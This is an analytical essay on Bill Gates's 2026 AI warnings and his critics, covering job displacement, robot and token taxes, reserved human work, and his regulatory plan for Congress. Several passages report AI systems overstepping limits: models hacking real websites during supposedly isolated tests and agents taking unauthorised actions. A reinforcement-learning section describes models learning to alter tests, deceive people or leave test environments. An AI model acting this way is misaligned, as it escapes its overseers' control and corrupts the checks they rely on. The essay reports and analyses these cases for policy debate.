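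In August 2026 Gates wrote that "many jobs will disappear forever". When machines took over farm work, people moved into jobs that needed human thought. Gates argues that AI can replace that thought too, so displaced workers can no longer rely on moving into those jobs. He also expects AI to spread "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations", in a passage quoted by Manufacturing Dive, because it runs on devices people already own and they can talk to it.

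Gates expects the biggest change to come when AI makes so few errors that nobody needs to check its work. A company that then replaces its staff can cut its prices, and its competitors must follow or lose customers. He expects smart robots to start competing for some construction and hospitality tasks by 2030. AI's ability at programming, the subject he knows best, seems to have convinced him. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tools are now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

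Mark Mills, who writes about technology and energy, thinks history is evidence against this forecast. In *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, Mills (2026) points out that the labour needed to make a car fell nearly fourfold between 1910 and 1930, and that President Kennedy was already worried about automation in the 1960s. Neither episode led to permanent mass unemployment. Mills also says the economist David Autor found that 60% of the job categories of about 1950 have disappeared. Autor and his colleagues actually found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. This finding is about new work, and it supports Mills's argument better than his own version does.

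The history is strong evidence about machines that left most thinking to people. But people got the new jobs of the 20th century partly because nothing else could do them, so the history is much weaker evidence about machines that think. Mills needs to explain why AI wouldn't do most of the new jobs too, and past productivity figures don't explain that.

Gates's argument also has a gap, because even if AI can do every job, there may not be enough computers and robots to do all of them at once, and people can still do the rest. Their pay could be low, though. If robots that do a certain job are plentiful at $10 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than that to do it.

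So far, labour market data fit both men's views. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford finding that employment fell roughly 13% among entry-level workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, doubts that young workers are suffering most. He cites a rise in postings aimed at recent graduates, from 11.7% of all US job postings in late 2022 to 12.6% in late 2025, and an unemployment rate of only 4.1% in July 2026 (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings*, 2026).

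Both findings can be true, because young programmers can lose work while hospitals and shops hire other graduates. Job postings also measure openings rather than hires. Gates says that AI has hit white-collar jobs only "modestly" so far, so he and Gupta disagree mainly about the next ten years. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he says he would "love to be convinced" that he is wrong, but he would stake his reputation on the forecast.

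### Taxing tokens and robots

Gates now wants a robot tax on machines that do work people used to do for pay, and a token tax on AI use, measured in tokens. He says an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot at once, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". His taxes would slow this replacement "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He does not propose a rate.

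A modest robot tax would do little to narrow the cost gap in Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. US employers pay 7.65% of most wages in payroll tax, which adds $1.53 an hour and brings the worker's cost to $21.53. The same rate on the robot adds about $0.77 and brings its cost to $10.77. The robot still costs half as much as the worker, and making their costs equal would take a robot tax of about 115%.

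The tax deduction for robots matters less than Gates implies, because employers deduct wages too. An immediate write-off mainly changes the timing. At the US corporate rate of 21%, a $100,000 robot saves its owner $21,000 in tax whether the owner deducts the cost at once or in equal parts over five years. At 5% interest, getting the full saving at the start is worth about $1,900 more.

The tax system still favours machines once other taxes are counted. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. This bias matters when a person and a machine cost nearly the same. A robot at $21 an hour is cheaper than the $20 worker today, but a 7.65% tax on the robot would raise its cost to $22.61, and the worker would keep the job. If robots got 20% cheaper every year, though, the tax would delay the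 switch by only about four months. Mills's reply to Gates, that businesses replace people because of technology and not tax, is right for the $10 robot.

The tax would also raise too little to replace the revenue governments lose. On a $20 hourly wage, the employer and the worker together pay $3.06 an hour in payroll tax, before any income tax. The tax on the robot would raise a quarter of that. A rate high enough to fill the gap would slow automation more and raise the cost of everything robots make.

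A token tax also has problems. Gupta points out that the price of some OpenAI models has fallen by more than 95% in several years. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but 200% to a price of 50 cents. Lawmakers could avoid this by taxing a percentage of the price. Gupta also warns that a tax collected through AI companies would miss large employers that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Gates wants to exempt uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but these may be hard to separate from other uses when a clinic has one model that both helps its doctors and replaces its receptionist.

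Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a token tax bill in the same month as Gates's essay. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, he says the tax would apply to tokens or sales revenue, whichever is higher, so that companies can't avoid it by redefining a token. The rate would start low and rise if AI caused heavy job losses. The money would pay for new jobs, because he thinks retraining alone would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". In an article, Casar's office cites a telephone fee that the government adjusts every quarter, which suggests tax rates can change faster than Gupta assumes.

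Economists have mostly disliked the robot tax since 2017. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, asked why Gates would single out robots and not the kiosks that print boarding passes (Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*). He called the tax "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University said that robots sometimes make workers more productive, so taxing them could reduce hiring and wages (Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Extending the tax to AI software partly answers Summers's objection about kiosks, but it doesn't answer Seamans's.

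Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, responds to Gates in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026). He agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the taxes that fund the safety net. Gates's remedies are new institutions, taxes on AI and robots, and keeping some work for people. Etzioni expects two of the three to fail and argues for a different approach.

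### Human Reserved

Human Reserved is Gates's name for work that machines could do but society decides to keep for people. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. The idea came partly from watching carers look after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) contrasts this reasoning with the usual argument for keeping a human in charge, which is that AI makes mistakes. Unlike Gates's argument, that one gets weaker as AI improves.

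Gates gives two reasons for reserving some work for people. The first is that a person ought to do certain tasks, such as telling a patient that their disease is incurable. He also mentioned childcare and jury service to Axios. The second is that some workers have no other suitable work to move into. He writes that a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction can't be expected to find a job in elder care fulfilling. Protection for these workers could be temporary, with AI phased in over years or decades. In teaching and mental health care, a person would be in charge and would use AI.

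Gates leaves open who would decide which jobs to reserve for people, by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade when one country lets robots make something and another doesn't. His two reasons for reserving jobs suggest different answers. Where people value human contact, many will pay for it without a law, as they do at baseball games. They need a law mainly when somebody else makes the choice, such as a hospital that would save money by having a machine deliver the diagnosis. Where the aim is to protect a worker's income, the government could pay the worker directly, so Gates has to show that keeping the job is better. He would say that work also gives people dignity and company, which is true of many jobs but not all.

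Trade makes some jobs much easier to reserve for humans than others. A country can reserve childcare because it can't be imported. If it reserves factory work, its shops can still fill up with cheaper robot-made imports unless it taxes or bans them. Gates also expects some countries to insist on human carers for the old, while Japan, which is short of young workers, "may welcome a care-giving robot" (The National (2026)).

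Gates has tried to work out how much employment could be saved by reserving jobs for people. He told Axios that in "a very extreme form", 40% of jobs could be reserved at first, "but that's as high as I can get". He has used Claude to go through ways of reaching that figure, including shorter days and earlier retirement. If only reserved work remained and today's workers shared it equally, a 40-hour week would shrink to 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, compared with the three days he had described to Noah. Hourly pay would have to be two and a half times as high to keep their incomes level. Gupta proposes a four-day week instead, which he says could absorb the loss of 20% of human work to AI. Hourly pay would need to rise by only a quarter, but a four-day week would not be nearly enough if Gates is right about how much work AI will replace.

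Gates accepts that his proposals are inefficient. He writes that his critics overlook "the broader value of work for individuals and society", and that with so much innovation society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people in work. This is a reasonable defense of the robot tax, since a much richer society could easily bear a small tax on machines. The argument is less convincing for his upper limit, because keeping machines out of 40% of jobs would be very inefficient, and people who need cheap care or housing would pay for much of that inefficiency.

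## Why did Gates turn to alarm in 2026, and what does he want governments to do?

In his annual letter of 9 January 2026, Gates wrote that his optimism came "with footnotes". The most serious was bioterrorism. According to *From Bioterrorism To Job Losses* (Jain, 2026), he thought a small group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic. He had been warning about pandemics since 2015, but in 2023 he had mentioned bioterrorism only in passing. He also wrote that AI would "change society the most" of anything humans had created (Pringle, 2026), and that people should use the year to prepare.

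By August, Gates had decided that governments were not preparing for AI. On 26 August he published *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, under the headline "The turbulent AI era is here". He wrote, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." Apart from job losses, he expects most people to feel the harm through fraud, deepfakes and surveillance. He also worries about weapons that let governments kill without a person making the decision, and about AI companions. He argues that a companion that is always available and never gets angry could keep children from learning to get on with people who are different from them.

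His language got stronger in the autumn. In late September he told television's *Meet the Press* that AI was "powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". Two days later he told Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcaster, that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing", according to *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). By October he was planning what *Scoop* (Olson, 2026) called a "comeback tour" for AI safety. At an Axios summit on 3 December he said he would be stunned if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyberattack in the news. His open letter to the incoming Congress came out the next day.

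### What changed his mind

Gates became alarmed partly because Claude Code had surpassed him as a programmer, and partly because AI companies had gone past their own warning signs. He told GeekWire that people in the industry had for years named points at which they would stop and think hard: AI that makes bioweapons or cyberattacks easier, machines that people come to depend on emotionally, mass job losses and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said in August. By late September he was telling Klein that AI had crossed the biological and cyber thresholds early in the year.

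The evidence is better for cyberattack. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gates pointed to models that find flaws in code people had been checking for more than 20 years. Anthropic had restricted access to one such model, Mythos, in April because it could launch attacks. AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also hacked real websites during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. Gates told Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters that these incidents "should blow people's minds".

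Gates says that small groups can now design a new pathogen, which once took the resources of a state. Making one also takes laboratory skill. In a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site and its partners in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Those who had language models completed the whole series no more often than those who had only the internet. But the models were a year older than the ones Gates has in mind, and he also worries about people with some training. He says an attack might kill a billion people, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

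He also makes the companies' promises sound firmer than they were. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, for example, committed it to pause only if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that a new model would help novices with biological weapons, it added safeguards and released the model. Gates's description of the industry in August as "full speed ahead" is also not quite accurate. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice in less than three months to investigate agents that acted outside their limits, and Anthropic had temporarily halted training of some models after Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British government test.

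Gates says that executives are much more worried in private than in public. In the New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he said they warn each other to keep quiet because such talk is bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". Nobody can check his account of private conversations, but some of the worry is now public. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to pace development of the strongest models, and Altman acknowledged that the industry might need to slow down.

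Gates's last reason for alarm was the risk of losing control of AI. He told GeekWire about a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable, and that advanced models could work against their makers. "I mean, what kind of risk have we chosen to run here?" Gates said.

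He described how this could happen on the technology podcast Decoder in October, and Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026) excerpts the interview in Chinese. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts and strengthen whatever scored well. If they leave a rule out of the scoring, the model may learn to break it. For example, a model that gets points when a program passes its tests can learn to alter the tests. Gates says a model does not need to be conscious to learn to deceive people or try to leave its test environment, and that such behavior is a failure of control. In 2023 he had taken comfort in AI's inability to set its own goals, but his new argument, like Bostrom's, applies even if AI can't set them.

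Gates still considers misuse by people a more imminent danger than loss of control. He doesn't think AI can yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and an off switch would not stop a terrorist whose model is doing what he asks. To prevent such misuse, Gates says, the authorities need records of how people use the models. At the Axios summit he gave another reason to distrust off switches, which is that turning AI off could be a disaster once hospitals, power grids and cyber defences depend on it (Bragg, 2026, *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). This would also make people slow to use the switch if they lost control.

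### How much of this is a reversal?

Gates has clearly reversed two of his four premises of 2023. The first was that most problems AI causes have precedents. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he calls the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading", although in 2023 he compared AI's effect on jobs to that of the personal computer. He now argues that people have no experience of a technology that spreads so fast and can think as they do. He still uses older technologies as models for regulation. When Klein asked him about leaving safety to the companies, he replied that drugs, aircraft and cars all have to meet safety rules. The car is a better example here than it was in 2023, because he uses it only to show that a dangerous product needs safety rules as well as lawsuits.

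The second and more important reversal is on loss of control, which he had said was no more urgent than before.

Gates still thinks AI can counter the harms of AI, but he now doubts that the defence will be ready in time, a concern he had not discussed in 2023. In the August essay, he writes that attackers are gaining abilities "faster than the defenders can fix all the weaknesses". He wants defenders to use AI and asks Congress to pay for it.

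Gates has hardly changed his mind about governments. In 2023 he thought they could adapt if they moved fast, and he now thinks they have not done so. He told Axios that neither American party was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this". His bleakest forecast, "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", applied only "on the current course and speed", so it is compatible with what he wrote in 2023, when he was optimistic that people would act.

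His view of a slowdown is partly new. He writes that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI globally, but doesn't expect one. His 2023 objection, that a pause by one group would achieve little, wouldn't apply to a global plan. But he had also written that nobody should try to stop people from implementing new developments in AI, and he no longer believes that. In August he wrote that he had always wished innovation could go faster, but that his feelings about AI were "more complicated", and by December he described them as "different".

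### Seven steps for Congress

Gates addressed his letter to the members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 and asked them to act in their first 100 days. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, calls it a rare request from him for specific domestic laws. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, and Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, list what he asks of lawmakers:

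1. Use AI in their own offices, for example to analyse bills and budgets.
2. Pay for trials of AI in public services, and keep human help available.
3. Create one office in the executive branch to direct AI policy across federal agencies.
4. Track job losses, start retraining now, change tax rules to favour employment and consider reserving some work for people.
5. Regulate the most powerful models.
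6. Set standards for AI companions that children use, with age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships.
7. Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and build an early warning system that uses AI.

The fifth step is to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies would have to share their safety evaluations with the government before releasing such a model, and to report serious incidents. Nobody could release a sufficiently powerful model in a form that lets users remove its safeguards. Federal regulators would have the power to enforce these rules.

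Gates wants all this to be compulsory because he thinks the voluntary system is of little use. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order also bars officials from turning the programme into a licensing requirement. Gates told GeekWire, "The whole thing seems so empty to me," and asked what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it. Unless testers can delay a release, the company decides whether to hold back a model with a dangerous ability.

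Gates was impatient with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for the same reason. Hassabis had proposed a testing body like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Gates told Reuters that this was "a silly conversation", like arguing over which restaurant to meet in to discuss taxation. He wanted to settle the criteria and the consequences first.

Gates partly answers his own question in the letter. Regulators could act on what they found, but lawmakers would still have to decide what "sufficiently powerful" means. In August he had suggested compulsory monitoring for any model that can design new molecules. That would cover the models that pose the danger he fears most, but also many of those he hopes will discover drugs. Monitoring need not stop drug discovery, though filters can hinder it. He told Klein that Anthropic had made the filters on its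 strongest models too strict, so people asking about cancer got a weaker model.

### Open-weight models

The ban on removable safeguards would affect open-weight models most. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, keep records and cut off customers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the company cannot see how the copies are used or recall them.

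Gates told Klein that such models could stay free and customisable, but would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. Hospitals and researchers could then no longer download these models and run them privately. The rule would also not affect powerful models that people have already downloaded, and foreign developers could keep publishing new ones unless their own governments stopped them.

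Defenders of open-weight models argue that such models let outsiders study how AI works and stop a few companies from controlling it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor these models for danger but not yet restrict them. Gates has some sympathy with the worry about control, which he raised himself in 2016. If he is right that the strongest models can help someone start a pandemic, the case for keeping those models off private computers is strong. The case is much weaker for the small models that a rural clinic might use, and a law could treat the two differently.

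### China and a global body

A national law can't deal with risks that cross borders, so Gates also wants a new international organisation. He would model it on nuclear inspections, international aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Nuclear inspectors visit sites to check what governments have declared. Countries agree on common aviation standards and enforce them at home. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

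The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent because it worked, but it had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Nobody has a harmless substitute for a model whose general abilities make it both useful and dangerous. Inspectors would probably have to start with the large data centres that train frontier models, because these are much easier to find than copies of a model.

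Any such body would need China's participation. Gates met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in June 2023, and Dastin reports that he was the first foreign entrepreneur Xi had hosted since the pandemic. In August 2026 Gates's staff were trying to arrange another meeting, tentatively for November. Gates said Xi "might be surprised by how vehement I am". He wanted to propose that countries monitor AI's ability to create molecules and assist biological attacks. He thought China might agree to restrict dangerous models if the United States did so first, and that "the whole world would go along with that".

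Gates is more hopeful about this than about a slowdown, but the two views are consistent. A slowdown would require each country to give up an advantage over its rivals, whereas no government gains when a terrorist releases a disease. Asking China to restrict open-weight models would be harder, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. In December Gates asked for progress with China on cyber and biological risks by the time Trump hosts the 2027 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China.

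The two governments were already talking, and in early August Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was due to host Xi in September for a summit on AI risk. It also reported that members of both American parties were introducing bills to oversee frontier models. Gates's complaint that there is no plan is therefore fairer as a criticism of the lack of binding rules than of a lack of political attention.

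### What his critics say

Many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation, and CTV News expected them to push back against Gates's essay. Gates told Decoder that he is not a doomer, and he still expects great benefits in health and farming. He can be accused of alarmism for talking about a billion deaths without saying how likely such an event is. But his proposals don't depend on a death toll that high, because an attack that killed ten thousand people would be reason enough to test models before release.

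Other opponents accept that AI has risks but would leave companies and the courts to manage them. Klein described this as the governing view in Washington, held by Trump, his adviser David Sacks and to some extent Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. They argue that a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a strong incentive to prevent it, and knows its product better than any regulator does. Gates replies that victims may never find out who used an open-weight model to attack them. He also thinks competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, making it larger adds no further deterrent, so liability works worst for the disasters Gates fears most.

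Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots are things people design and own, and that treating them as persons lets their makers avoid responsibility. Gates is open to this criticism when he calls AI "an evolutionary milestone" and tells Congress that it thinks like a human. But he agrees with much of her conclusion. He told Decoder that he dislikes that Anthropic encourages humanlike behaviour in its models, and that the moral status of AI should not be a priority. He also makes demands of companies. Bryson's argument makes clear whom to hold responsible if developers build something they can't control, though it does not remove the danger that they will.

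Some doubts about Gates himself stem from his closeness to the AI industry. That closeness has advantages. He argues that a warning from an "innovation lover" may be "even more poignant", and his contacts are useful. *Bill Gates plans a bigger AI safety push* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told one person he consulted, "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can." But in August he wrote that AI companies should not lead the search for solutions, and in December he endorsed proposals from Amodei and from OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman. Their companies sell access to closed models and compete with free ones, so limits on open-weight models would help them, as well as Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI. The limits may still be justified, but Congress has good reason to get its definition of a dangerous model from someone else.
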